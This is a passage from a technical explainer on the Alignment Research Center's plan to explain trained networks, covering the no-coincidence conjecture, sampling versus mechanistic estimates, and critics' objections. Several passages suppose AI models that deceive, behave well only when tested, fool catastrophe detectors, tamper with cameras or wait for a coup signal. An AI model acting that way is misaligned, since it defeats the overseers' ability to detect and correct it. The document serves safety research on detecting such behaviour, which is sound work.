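Even an explainer that follows every update must choose which facts to put in π, because π can't hold them all. In a forum discussion of ARC's agenda, one commenter argued that gradient descent already solves this kind of problem.

Adjusting a network's weights to lower the loss sorts facts into those it memorises and those it replaces with a general rule, though nobody knows how to write down in advance which facts belong in which group. A large language model doesn't have enough weights to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every other object, so it needs a general rule about falling. It also has to memorise facts that don't follow from any rule, such as which surname follows a particular first name. Before anyone had trained such a model, a sceptic could have argued from this difficulty that it would never work.

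The commenter hoped that explanations could work the same way. Researchers would define a loss for explanations, closely modelled on the training loss, and minimise it. Any facts left unexplained would be ones the network had memorised. If the network behaved deceptively because of some internal reasoning, that behaviour would not be memorised, so π would have to explain it.

The analogy makes it more believable that nobody would need to sort the facts by hand. But it relies on the two losses being parallel, and a critic in the same discussion doubted that they could be. Gradient descent only has to store what improves the network's predictions. An explanation would also have to capture hidden bad intentions that don't affect training performance, without using capacity on the many other things that don't affect it either. This is the problem of capacity allocation, and the critic could not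 see what loss would solve it.

In 2026, ARC answered by changing what it wants explanations to do. It had previously imagined an estimator that took a quantity X and an argument π about that quantity, so someone had to choose which quantities to find arguments about. Now it imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the available computing time, and a single π for the whole network. For a network with a trillion parameters, π would also have roughly a trillion parameters. Training would produce the network and π together, and π would help to answer typical questions about the network, including ones nobody had thought of during training.

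Under this design, nobody has to choose which of the network's many minor details to explain. If a detail has no underlying structure, π omits it and G_m takes longer to do the calculation, as with the earlier circuit that depends on only ten of its input bits.

ARC makes an exception for very specific questions. If a question takes n bits to write down, G may need up to n extra bits of advice. One way to see why is to treat the question as part of the network. Together they have |θ| + n bits, so the mainline MSP allows an explanation of length O(|θ| + n). If the context c encodes a program, the extra advice could describe that program, which π alone cannot do.

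The extra advice is short compared with π. A 1,000-bit question would add about 1,000 bits to an explanation with a trillion parameters. Finding those bits could still be hard, since there are 2^1,000 strings of that length. If a program found the question by searching for inputs that make the network misbehave, an explainer could in principle follow that search too, just as E follows training, but it would have no search to follow if someone just gave it the question.

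ARC acknowledges that the 2026 design is more ambitious than the one it replaced. An explanation of one behaviour could ignore most of the network, but the new π has to cover everything structured that the network has learned. In return, ARC expects the later stages of its plan to be easier if the explanation works.

### From training to a safety estimate

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes one use for π, in a simple scheme for making a network safer. Developers first build a catastrophe detector, a program that labels each of the network's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They might build it from existing AI models that investigate each output at length. One process then looks for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as frequent as possible, while another adjusts the network to make them rare on those inputs.

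Both processes require an estimate of how often the detector outputs 1, which is hard to get by sampling when catastrophes are rare. A sufficiently capable network might also fool the detector. Better estimates of the detector's output would not solve that problem, and ARC hopes to deal with it separately.

In the Alignment Research Center's more recent account, Winer describes how explanations would replace sampling:

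1. Monitor training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert the structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs that the network will receive, and estimate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the network to make that estimate acceptably small.

The estimator would calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the mechanism behind it, as in the example of the three conditions, so the developers would not have to wait for one to show up in testing.

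Winer thinks monitoring the training run is necessary for estimates that hold up against an adversary. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the result reveals more than its inputs and outputs. An explainer that saw only the finished network would fail on weights scrambled in this way. The pipeline therefore needs access to the training run, which may be unavailable for a network that somebody else trained.

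The train-and-explain version doesn't directly cover the last step of the pipeline. Under that principle, every training method has an explainer. But once developers train against the estimates, the estimates become part of the training method, and the new method may need a different explainer. The developers could check the finished network with the new explainer, but if the result was bad and they trained against that too, they would change the method again. A useful explainer would have to keep working while training pushed down the estimates based on it, which is why Winer says the estimator must be adversarially robust.

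The other steps are at very different stages. ARC has estimators that beat sampling on several kinds of random problem, including networks with random weights. It has spent very little time on describing realistic inputs, although Winer now sees that as a series of well-defined technical questions. The step from structure to advice extends the argument from random networks to trained ones, but Winer writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign.

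In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. Those goals include finding explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, and extending the methods to networks trained on real-world data. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

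## The view that trained networks hold facts with no internal explanation

Whether a random reversible circuit has property P depends only on its gates and wires, whereas a language model's low loss depends on how well its weights match text that people wrote about the world. David Matolcsi makes the most detailed case that ARC's explanations cannot handle this dependence on outside text. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. He says he never fully understood the thinking of the agenda's main architects, so ARC may have had answers he didn't know about. ARC nonetheless recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

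### "Barack" and "Obama"

GPT-2, an early language model, usually continues "Barack" with "Obama". Explaining how the weights compute this continuation is different from explaining why it lowers the model's loss. It lowers the loss because the two words usually appear together in the training text, and nothing in the weights explains why they do. A full explanation would have to include the 2008 election, the economic conditions behind it, and so on back to the Big Bang. Matolcsi calls such a fact an *empirical regularity*, meaning that the network has learned it from data and nothing inside the network explains it further.

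The same is true of one of ARC's own early examples of behaviour it might explain in GPT-3, the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile". An explanation could trace the correlation through the weights, but it couldn't include the reason happy people smile.

So an explanation of low loss has to take some facts as given, and Matolcsi worries about how far this can go. Suppose a model behaves well in every test where the prompt asks it to. Someone could call this just another pattern from the training data and leave it unexplained. The explanation would then be useless for safety, because it would be the same for a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it is likely to be tested.

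A commenter on ARC's post about the conjecture asked whether "it has learned a compressed lookup table" would count as an explanation of a network's low loss if the network stored a compressed version of its training data and interpolated between the entries to answer. The commenter imagined a table full of special cases, with no separate compression algorithm, so the explanation would have to include the whole table. They also suspected that a language model's performance comes mostly from its vast knowledge and much less from anything like reasoning. If so, a correct explanation of low loss would be mostly a list of facts, and it would not rule out facts and rules of thumb interacting in dangerous ways.

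Neyman took this to be a question about how regularities like the one between "Barack" and "Obama" fit into an explanation. ARC's best guess at the time was that an explanation would be something like a model of the network's activations, which are the numbers its units output as it processes text. This model would learn the regularity just as the network did, so the regularity would be part of the explanation. Neyman added that the picture wasn't fully worked out and that he wouldn't know the answers to some follow-up questions.

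Neyman's answer shows that an explanation can contain brute facts. It can also be long enough to include them, since the weights already hold the table and the MSP allows advice of about the same length. But Matolcsi is asking for a rule for which facts can be left unexplained, and Neyman doesn't give one.

### The cost of explaining too much

When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to give the explaining algorithm a budget equal to some percentage of the training compute. A loss function would score its explanations according to how important it was to explain each part of the model's behaviour. The plan drew no sharp line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. The algorithm would start with whatever was easiest and most important to explain, and ARC hoped it would cover everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out. Capacity allocation is the problem of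 getting the algorithm to use this budget on the right questions.

The scoring rule has to treat "Obama follows Barack" as something like an axiom, so that trying to explain it doesn't improve the algorithm's score. But the rule must not treat a model's good behaviour in tests as an axiom. If the model behaves well because it seeks power and pretending to be nice helps it do so, finding those two facts should improve the score. Matolcsi saw no good plan for constructing a rule that meets both requirements.

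He gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. The model uses both facts but has not learned any theory that connects them. By most intuitive standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately, so a loss function that rewards better explanations would encourage the explainer to rediscover Newton's theory. Training never had to find that theory, so the compute used in training does not limit how much compute the explainer might need to find it. The explainer could use all its compute on physics and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception.

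ARC argues that explaining a network takes about as much compute as training it. That argument doesn't help here, because it covers only structure that a training update put into the weights.

One way around the problem would be for an explainer to ignore the model's picture of the world and cover only its reasoning, but Matolcsi doubts that the two can be separated. Parts of that picture may also need explaining. For example, if a model would attempt a coup on receiving a certain signal, estimating the risk involves the model's expectations about the inputs it will see after release. There could also be countless facts about its own workings that the model can't explain, just as people can't explain much of their own psychology.

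The explainer could instead be limited to what the model knows. Matolcsi worries that this relies too much on thinking of the model as a person. ARC was then studying small networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list, and he thought it would make no sense to ask what such a network understands.

ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector. This approach would treat the model and detector as one large network and explain only why that network rarely reports a catastrophe, which might make facts about apples irrelevant. Matolcsi agrees that this could help in theory, but says ARC had no plan for tracing the signal back from the detector to the parts of the model that matter.

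Pre-training makes this harder. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which probably still takes most of the compute, and only later train it for particular tasks. The explainer would have to start during pre-training, when the only thing to explain is low prediction loss, and find an explanation general enough to adapt to any behaviour that matters later. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in principle, because the model itself gains general abilities in pre-training that later training adapts, but he finds it daunting.

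He gives the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of success, and says his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. He says the stakes are so high that if he raised his estimate slightly just to avoid seeming overconfident, he would be talking himself into working at ARC. Some of his objections are that part of the plan may be impossible, but most are that it is extremely ambitious and ARC had almost nothing in place. He still thought the research had a decent chance of producing a useful empirical technique.

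His estimate also predates ARC's 2026 redesign, under which the explanation only has to cover structure the network has learned. The explanation then doesn't need to derive gravity, because training never put gravity into the weights. This answers the apples-and-Moon objection for the network itself, assuming some method can find all the learned structure within the budget. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC can't yet do this even for the simplest networks.

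### Which facts may be taken as given

Hilton first responded to Matolcsi that ARC's work could be valuable without the full plan. He thought the best case for it rested on an intermediate goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. Matolcsi replied that even this goal requires an answer to the problem of empirical regularities, unless ARC is content to explain a few specific networks one at a time.

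After more thought and discussion with others, Hilton largely agreed. Any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from real-world data, so ARC can't avoid the question in practice. He still thought it easier to work out what an explanation is first, because that should make the problem of data more concrete, but he saw value in working on both partly in parallel.

Hilton and his colleagues came up with only one possible exception, which was to make everything formal. A generative network would turn random numbers into realistic inputs, and a second network would serve as the catastrophe detector. How often the detector fires is then a purely mathematical question. But the generator can only produce realistic inputs if it has learned from real data, so its weights contain the same kind of brute facts. ARC could also run an explainer alongside the generator's training, which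 might reduce the computation needed, but the explainer would still need a way to determine what to take as given. Hilton did not find this application especially compelling.

ARC's 2026 position makes a distinction that its earlier plan lacked. ARC was previously willing to treat some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. This was alarming, because if an explanation can include the queen's value as a brute fact, it is hard to say why it can't also include "the model tells the truth" as one.

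ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. Suppose a chess-playing network is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent if it loses its queen. An estimator should deduce this figure mechanistically, and more accurately than playing out games would. It can take as given only facts about data from an unknown source.

"Obama follows Barack" is clearly a fact about the data. It is less clear whether the model M's good behaviour is one too, because someone could describe the data as a random sample with every example where M misbehaves removed. ARC answers that this description is about as complicated as M itself, so no learning method biased toward simple hypotheses would select it. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simpler, since it takes up only a tiny set of M's parameters. ARC hopes to find a large collection of facts this simple and deduce M's performance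 from them.

This argument is most convincing when a lot happens inside the model. If M's good behaviour comes from algorithms for planning and memory, then it follows from simpler facts about the data together with M's computations, and a preference for simplicity favours the account that separates the data from the computations. ARC accepts that some data has no simpler description. If someone trains a network on pairs x and f(x) for a completely random function f, no explanation of the pairs is shorter than the pairs themselves. ARC considers this less of a concern for safety because it thinks a model can only be misaligned if it does interesting work internally.

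The argument depends on how simplicity is measured. The estimator already has M's weights, so if hypotheses about the data can refer to them, the hypothesis that M behaves well on the data takes only a few words to state. ARC therefore has to score hypotheses without letting them refer to M. It could do this by learning about the data separately, but it would then also need some assurance that it learns the facts M relies on.

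### Learning about the world from samples

Sampling the world seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Writing for the Alignment Research Center, Winer accepts that nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often they ask for relationship advice. Someone has to measure it. He thinks this is safe because gradient descent has optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised the world in this way. So ARC can learn about the world from samples as long as its analysis of the model is mechanistic. (The distinction is less clean when the inputs come from people trying to make the model misbehave, or from other AI models.)

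In Winer's simplest example, the inputs x follow a Gaussian distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean, and the goal is to estimate the average of f(x) from T samples. A sampler runs f on every sample and averages the results. Winer would use the samples only to estimate the mean of x, and would then calculate the average of f over the resulting Gaussian. The expected squared error is proportional to 1/T for both methods, but the constant is smaller for Winer's.

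A rough calculation, which is not ARC's, shows how large the gain can be. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and f(x) is 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The true average of f is about 0.00135. Of 10,000 samples, typically 13 or 14 are above 3, and the sampling estimate has a typical error of about 0.00037, more than a quarter of the true value. The same samples determine the mean of x to within about 0.01, and calculating the average of f from this estimated mean gives a typical error of about 0.00004. The squared error is about 70 times smaller. There is no gain if f(x) = x, because both methods return the same number.

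The gain depends on the inputs following a bell curve of known width. If 1% of them came from a curve five times as wide, the true average would be about 0.004, three times as high. Winer's method would still return about 0.00135 however many samples it had, while the sampler would converge on the right answer. To apply this approach to a chatbot, ARC would need a family of distributions that describes what people type. Winer suggests richer families, such as the outputs of a generative network with unknown weights, and thinks ARC can often beat sampling there too. The Gaussian example is good evidence that someone can learn about the inputs from samples and still reason mechanistically about f, but ARC has not carried out its plan to do the same for real text.

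ARC would use a similar approach for a model's outside tools. A model might run code in a Python interpreter, search the web or talk to people, and Matolcsi points out that its weights can't contain all the information about these. ARC's answer when he worked there was that an explanation should contain as much information about them as the model does. He couldn't see how to reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining why the model actually succeeds, and not just why it predicts that it will.

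In 2026 ARC answered that the explanation should include learned facts about the environment, such as the fact that typing an expression into a calculator gives the correct result. The method would learn these facts by minimising a prediction loss, much as the model does. ARC acknowledges that this raises capacity allocation again, because the method has to select which facts to learn. It proposes learning everything needed to predict the model's loss, which it thinks would include everything the model could have learned by minimising that loss.

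If this works, the example of the apples and the Moon should pose no special difficulty, because the method would learn about the world in roughly the way the model did. Nothing in particular would lead it to discover gravity if the model hadn't. But ARC says this part of its agenda has received less attention, and that it could test the idea fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Christiano accepts that the learned hypotheses about the world will have to generalise well to new data, so this part of the plan would still depend on learning from examples.

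Matolcsi also worries about explanations that refer to goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, and he thinks explanations of AI behaviour will need similar steps. But suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the explanation is that it is competent and has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond. That explanation fits both an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

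Christiano's picture of an explanation avoids this problem for the model's own behaviour. If a chess-playing model stopped trying to win, an estimator would never report that fact, but its estimate of the model's chance of winning would fall, because the explanation captures how trying leads to winning. ARC has not yet built such an explanation. It agrees that if the AI delegates its task to another AI, uncertainty about the second AI remains, and it does not promise to remove that uncertainty.

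### Doubts about pure computation

The 2026 position relies more on the claim that pure computation always has an explanation. ARC itself points out that if it fails to explain a chess-playing network, it can no longer blame empirical regularities. Matolcsi finds the no-coincidence principle at least somewhat plausible for pure mathematics, but dubious even there.

His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, the claim that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of +1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. The example is awkward for ARC but is far from a refutation,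 because people have often taken a long time to find explanations in mathematics.

Westover, who has tried to find test cases for the principle, expects it to fail in general. Westover does expect it to hold for many "squishy" (roughly, compressible) systems, but for "dumb reasons".

Westover's work on ARC's triangle-counting theorem shows what a dumb reason might look like. A program can detect an outrageous number of triangles without any advice. It flags any graph in which some point has far more neighbours than expected. In every other graph, each point has few enough neighbours that the program can count the triangles directly. This takes about n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is slower than ARC's verifier but still fast. The program works because triangles are easy to count, so it provides little evidence about whether harder kinds of structure can be described.

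Westover hasn't found a counterexample. One attempt used logical formulas that no assignment of true and false values can satisfy. For random formulas with enough clauses, the known kinds of proof of this are usually exponentially long. But Westover set these cases aside after a correction from Hilton, because the principle only covers properties rare enough to pass Hilton's counting rule.

Westover then wondered why the principle isn't trivially true for properties that rare. Counting shows only that a random circuit is very unlikely to have property P by chance. A verifier must also accept every circuit that has P by design, however strange the design. Nobody has shown that a verifier can do this and still reject almost all random circuits, so Westover's doubt remains unresolved.

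Even if Westover is right, training on data full of patterns could produce the kind of compressible system for which Westover expects the principle to hold. ARC would need a separate argument that it does.

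## What the random-circuit conjecture implies about a trained network

One commenter on ARC's post said that ARC should aim to show that its conjecture about circuits implies the result it wants about neural networks. The post connects the two only through Gowers's general principle, which is too vague to serve as a step in a proof. But the conjecture is precise, so we can work out what it would imply about a trained network.

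The conjecture seems at first to imply a lot about trained networks, because its completeness clause covers every reversible circuit with property P, including any built from a trained network. The word "random" appears only in the soundness clause.

### Turning a network into a reversible circuit

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a network ever produces some output X, such as a command that switches off a safety system. Computers run networks on logic gates, so there is an ordinary circuit D that takes the network's input and outputs 1 exactly when the network would produce X. The weights are fixed, so they are part of D's wiring.

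The reduction that linked the conjecture to NP = coNP is in a footnote to the Alignment Research Center's post. It turns D into a reversible function C on three n-bit blocks x, y and z. C flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and changes nothing if D(x) = 1.

Applying C twice restores the original input, so C is reversible. When n = 2, for example, P concerns only inputs that end in 00. If D outputs 1 on x = 11, C leaves the input 11 01 00 unchanged, so the output still ends in 00 and P fails. If D outputs 0 on all four values of x, C turns every final 00 into 11, so P holds.

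C therefore has P exactly when D never outputs 1, that is, when D is unsatisfiable. ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" instead, which is apparently a mistake. The difference matters because the printed version would show that deciding P is NP-hard, while ARC's comparison with NP = coNP requires it to be coNP-hard.

The conjecture is about circuits made of small reversible gates, but the reduction only describes a function. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* notes that on four or more wires, three-bit gates cannot produce a rearrangement that takes an odd number of swaps unless the circuit has a spare wire. This does not rule out C, because C makes 2^(2n−1) swaps, an even number, for each x with D(x) = 0.

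A slightly different construction, not ARC's, gives the gates explicitly. The last n wires carry zeros on every input that matters for P, so the circuit can use them as scratch space. It evaluates D one gate at a time, writing each result on a fresh scratch wire. It then flips the last wire if D outputs 0, and runs the evaluation of D backwards to clear the scratch wires. An input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The whole circuit has only a few times as many gates as D. n must exceed the number of gates in D, and unused wires are left unchanged.

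For a network with 10^12 weights, processing one token takes about 10^12 multiplications and as many additions. If each multiplication and addition pair takes about a thousand logic gates, D would have roughly 10^15 gates.

The completeness clause implies that if the trained network never produces X, some advice string makes the verifier V accept its circuit. This holds regardless of how the network was trained.

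### What V's acceptance tells the developer

The conjecture doesn't let the developer reason in the other direction, from V accepting to the network being at least unlikely to produce X. Only the soundness clause limits what V may accept, and that clause applies only to typical random circuits.

A circuit built from a network is very different from a typical random circuit. ARC's recipe calls for n³ gates, but the construction above uses only a small multiple of n of them, so for large n almost all the gates do nothing. In a random circuit, each gate has a 1 in 40,320 chance of doing nothing, and the chance that at least half of them do nothing is below 10^(−2n³). For n = 10, that bound is 10^(−2,000).

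This lets us build a useless verifier that satisfies the conjecture. (The argument is not ARC's.) Suppose the conjecture is true and V satisfies both clauses. Define a new verifier V′ that first checks the list of gates. If at least half of them do nothing, V′ accepts without reading any advice. Otherwise it runs V.

V′ accepts everything that V accepts, so it satisfies the completeness clause. It also accepts some extra circuits, but they make up less than 10^(−2n³) of random circuits, so V′ satisfies the soundness clause too, unless V was already almost exactly at the 1% limit. Yet V′ accepts the circuit of every network, including one that always produces X, so the developer learns nothing from its acceptance.

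Padding the circuit with unnecessary gates would not help much. As long as the first 2n wires end up unchanged, V′ could recognise the circuit by running it once, because a random permutation has only a 1 in 2^(2n) chance of leaving those bits unchanged on a given input.

V′ is contrived, but the Alignment Research Center described something similar in the forum discussion when explaining why 99% is so much easier than 100%. V could begin by counting the gates of each type and flag any circuit whose proportions are far from random as "possibly structured". V only has to detect structure that could cause P. A random circuit with n = 10 has 1,000 gates, and the expected number that do nothing is about 0.025, so a circuit with hundreds of idle gates would fail this check.

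Even a verifier that checks for relevant structure may have to accept many circuits that lack P. In ARC's example of a circuit that leaves n wires unchanged and scrambles the rest, about 37% of such circuits have P. The percentage can be far smaller, as it is when n = 20 and the circuits leave only the first ten of their 60 wires unchanged. If we ignore those ten wires, 2^30 inputs end in twenty zeros, and each has a 1 in 2^20 chance of giving an output that also ends in twenty zeros. The expected number of such outputs is 1,024, so the chance that there are none, and the circuit therefore has P, is about 10^(−445).

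ARC's recipe can produce more than 10^29,000 circuits of this kind, so a huge number of them have P by luck. The completeness clause requires V to accept every circuit that has P. Unless some string distinguishes the lucky circuits from the others, V has to accept the whole class based on the ten unchanged wires. In that case, someone who knew only that V had accepted such a circuit would still have to put the chance of P at about 10^(−445).

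None of this rules out a better verifier. ARC hopes for one that accepts a network's circuit only when the advice describes structure that makes X unlikely, but the conjecture doesn't require a verifier to do this.

### Raising the 99%

An obvious fix is to make the soundness clause stricter. Glauber De Bona's *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, from March 2025, shows how to raise the 99% arbitrarily close to 100%, given one extra assumption. The paper starts with the weaker version of the conjecture, which applies the percentage only to circuits that lack P, and then extends the result to the original.

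Call a circuit a mistake if V accepts it with some string even though it lacks P. Mistakes make up at most 1% of the circuits that lack P. Each round of the method works as follows:

1. Anyone who has the right information can prove quickly that C is a mistake, by showing the string that V accepts and an input on which P fails. That makes "C is a mistake" an NP question.
2. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, which means that a fast program can translate any NP question into it. So there is a program f that turns C into a circuit f(C), and f(C) lacks P exactly when C is a mistake.
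3. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with suitable advice.

If C has P, then f(C) does too, so V accepts both. If V wrongly accepts C, then f(C) also lacks P, and the new verifier repeats the mistake only if V wrongly accepts f(C) too.

De Bona's extra assumption, called Reduction-Regularity, is that V won't always be wrong about both a circuit and its translation. More exactly, there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for any NP set containing at most 1% of the circuits lacking P, some translation f meets this condition: when C is random and f(C) lacks P, f(C) falls outside the set with probability at least δ. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ.

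Each round runs the previous verifier twice, so the running time grows quickly. If δ is 10%, it takes 88 rounds to bring the error rate from 1% to below one in a million. That requires 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, runs of V, on circuits that may grow with every translation. This still counts as polynomial time, because the number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of the circuit.

The assumption is uncertain. V's mistakes presumably share whatever structure caused them, and f might preserve that structure. De Bona finds the assumption quite reasonable, arguing that f could go through an unrelated problem on the way, which would probably remove the structure. ARC's researchers, replying under *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, did not see why the assumption should be true, though one of them found the amplified conjecture plausible.

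Granting the assumption doesn't help the developer. For any fixed error rate, circuits built from networks become rarer than that rate once n is large enough, so a verifier like V′ can still accept them all. ARC suspects that one could replace the 99% with all but an exponentially small fraction of circuits, such as 2^(−n). That fraction could still include every network circuit, since they make up less than 10^(−2n³) of all circuits.

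To exclude V′ this way, the permitted error rate would have to be smaller than a single circuit's share of all circuits. For n = 20 that share is about 10^(−56,000), and reaching it would take around 1.2 million rounds with δ at 10%. A verifier with an error rate below that share makes no mistakes. If it still ran in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC's researchers told De Bona that a verifier whose running time grew slowly enough as the error rate fell would also prove NP = coNP. Making the soundness clause strict enough to rule out errors on every network would therefore turn it into a claim that ARC rejects, so the clause would have to use some other distribution in place of random circuits.

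### If the conjecture is false

De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, but proving this would be extremely hard. If NP equalled coNP, the conjecture would be true, so a refutation would show that NP and coNP differ. It would also show that P and NP differ, which would settle the most famous open problem in computer science (here P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, not ARC's property).

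A commenter on ARC's post raised another difficulty. The conjecture allows any polynomial length and running time, so a counterexample has to be an infinite family of circuits. To show that the family is a counterexample, someone must prove that all its members have the property. That proof could then serve as the advice string for every member. ARC replied that this only rules out explicit counterexamples. Someone might still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without being able to say which.

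ARC expects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it, because nobody could rule out that some enormous circuit has property P by chance.

Refuting the conjecture also would not establish that AI models contain inscrutable circuits, although Dunbar and Aaronson infer that it would. The conjecture fails if every verifier that meets the soundness clause misses some circuits with property P, and those could be circuits that no training run would ever produce. So proving or refuting the conjecture would not settle whether a trained network has an explanation, although either result could reasonably change how likely someone thinks it is.

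### Low loss and the problem of sampling

The conjecture also differs from the example that motivates it. P is a claim that something never happens, whereas GPT-4's low training loss is an average over a finite set of examples. A verifier could compute that average without advice by running the network on every example, but this would give no insight into why the loss is low.

ARC's first formulation, about circuits that always output 1, had the same flaw. If random circuits behaved like random functions, a verifier that ran each circuit on twenty inputs and accepted if every output was 1 would wrongly accept about one random circuit in a million.

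ARC's second formulation used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. On the naive calculation this has probability e^(−2^n), the same as for P. This formulation also makes it impractical to test for the property by sampling. A typical random function outputs all zeros on about one input in 2^n, so for n = 100 a verifier would need around 10^30 runs to find one. But it kept the first formulation's other problem, that many natural kinds of random circuit are nearly always constant. If a circuit gives the same randomly chosen n-bit output every time, that output has only a 1 in 2^n chance of being all zeros, so almost every constant circuit would have the property that was supposed to be extremely unlikely.

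Reversible circuits can't be constant, and sampling still rarely finds an exception. The choice of gates still matters, though. A commenter pointed out that circuits made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, always send all zeros to all zeros. None of them has P, so a conjecture about such circuits would be trivially true. ARC avoids this by drawing from all 40,320 reversible gates. It accepts that a clever sampling method might still make the current version trivial, and says it would then revise the statement again.

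The commenter who wanted a direct link to networks also sketched the version for transformers, called the "transformer performance no-coincidence conjecture". It requires a deterministic verifier, and the text can come from any computable random process that is far more predictable than uniformly random characters.

The commenter argued that testing a transformer T on a few texts would not trivialise this, because a few bad results can't rule out a low average loss. That is correct if the verifier has to be certain about T, but a verifier can make the risk of error negligible. Suppose there are 65,536 possible tokens, so guessing evenly gives a loss of 16 bits per token, and any higher loss counts as 16. Say that T has the property if its average loss is at most 4 bits, and suppose that nearly all random transformers average at least 15. A verifier that runs T on 100 random texts, and accepts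 if the average loss is below 10, has less than a one in a hundred million chance of being wrong, whether T has the property or averages at least 15 bits.

The verifier also has to accept every transformer with low loss, including any that happen to do badly on the texts in its list. A longer list solves this. For transformers with 10^12 bits of weights, a list of about 2.5 trillion random texts would almost certainly give every low-loss setting of the weights an average below 10. The number of texts needed grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

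Two conditions remain. First, because the verifier is deterministic, it must be able to generate its list with a pseudorandom method, which most complexity theorists think would work. Second, the process must produce text reasonably quickly, whereas the commenter only required it to be computable. If both conditions hold, the transformer conjecture is true for a reason unrelated to the structure of transformers.

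Such a verifier relies on induction, which ARC distinguished from the no-coincidence principle in the same discussion, using the digits of π. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, induction would lead us to expect the same percentage among later digits. The no-coincidence principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might or might not apply to later digits.

Sampling is much weaker on very small probabilities. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out that it would take about 2^256 samples to tell whether a circuit outputs 1 with probability 2^(−256) or 2^(−512). For many circuits, an argument from the circuit's structure can distinguish the two in exponentially less time. A conjecture about networks would therefore have to concern rare events, like the output X, or demand more than a yes or no answer, as the matching sampling principle (MSP) does.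 Otherwise sampling would make it trivial.

### Length

The completeness clause allows the advice string to have any polynomial length. For the circuit with 10^15 gates, a string whose length grew with the square of the circuit's size would have around 10^30 bits. If V's running time grew with the cube, V would take 10^45 steps, or about 3 × 10^19 years on a computer that performed 10^18 steps a second. Polynomial bounds also don't constrain any single network, since they only restrict how fast the length and running time grow across an infinite family. A verifier for one particular circuit could have the answer built in.

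ARC guesses that the advice can be only slightly longer than the circuit. More precisely, its length would be *quasi-linear*, which means the size of the circuit multiplied by some power of its logarithm. This guess fits a broader belief at ARC that, in the right formal language, an explanation is not much longer than the statement it explains. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi illustrates this belief with the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Any proof is probably extremely long, but mathematicians find a simple argument convincing. If whether one number is prime is roughly independent of whether the other is, then given the known density of primes, there should be infinitely many such pairs.

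For a network, even a quasi-linear advice string could be too long. Suppose a network has 10^12 weights at 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits in total. If it reads 1,000 tokens, it uses each weight about 1,000 times, and a circuit needs separate gates for each use. The circuit would have around 10^18 gates, and advice of that length would be about 60,000 times as long as the weights. ARC's later limit of O(|θ|) in the MSP is a much stronger claim, and it doesn't follow from the conjecture about circuits.

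### Finding the string

If the conjecture is true, V exists and each circuit with P has a suitable string, but the conjecture doesn't provide a way to find either. ARC is fairly optimistic that researchers can find a specific verifier that probably satisfies the conjecture, even if nobody could ever prove that it does.

Finding the strings is a separate problem, because a short string can be easy to check and very hard to find. Westover's notes, *refuting NCP*, mention a standard example called a planted clique. For instance, someone could connect each pair among a million points with probability 1/2, then secretly choose 100 points and connect all of them to each other. The chance that a random graph of this size contains such a group is below 10^(−1,000), so the group calls for an explanation. A list of the 100 points takes about 2,000 bits, and a computer can check it by looking up 4,950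 connections. But without the list, there is no known fast method for finding hidden groups much smaller than about 1,000 points in a graph of this size.

In this example a suitable string obviously exists, because the list proves that the group is there. Property P is a harder case because it is the absence of something. So the example supports only the narrower point that guaranteeing something exists doesn't provide a way to find it. The Alignment Research Center added the train-and-explain version of the MSP for this reason. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that his main focus would be building techniques to find explanations.

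The conjecture gives a developer no way to tell why a search for advice failed. The network might produce X on some input, in which case there may be no advice string to find, or the network might be safe and the search not good enough.

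## What replaces "random" for a trained network

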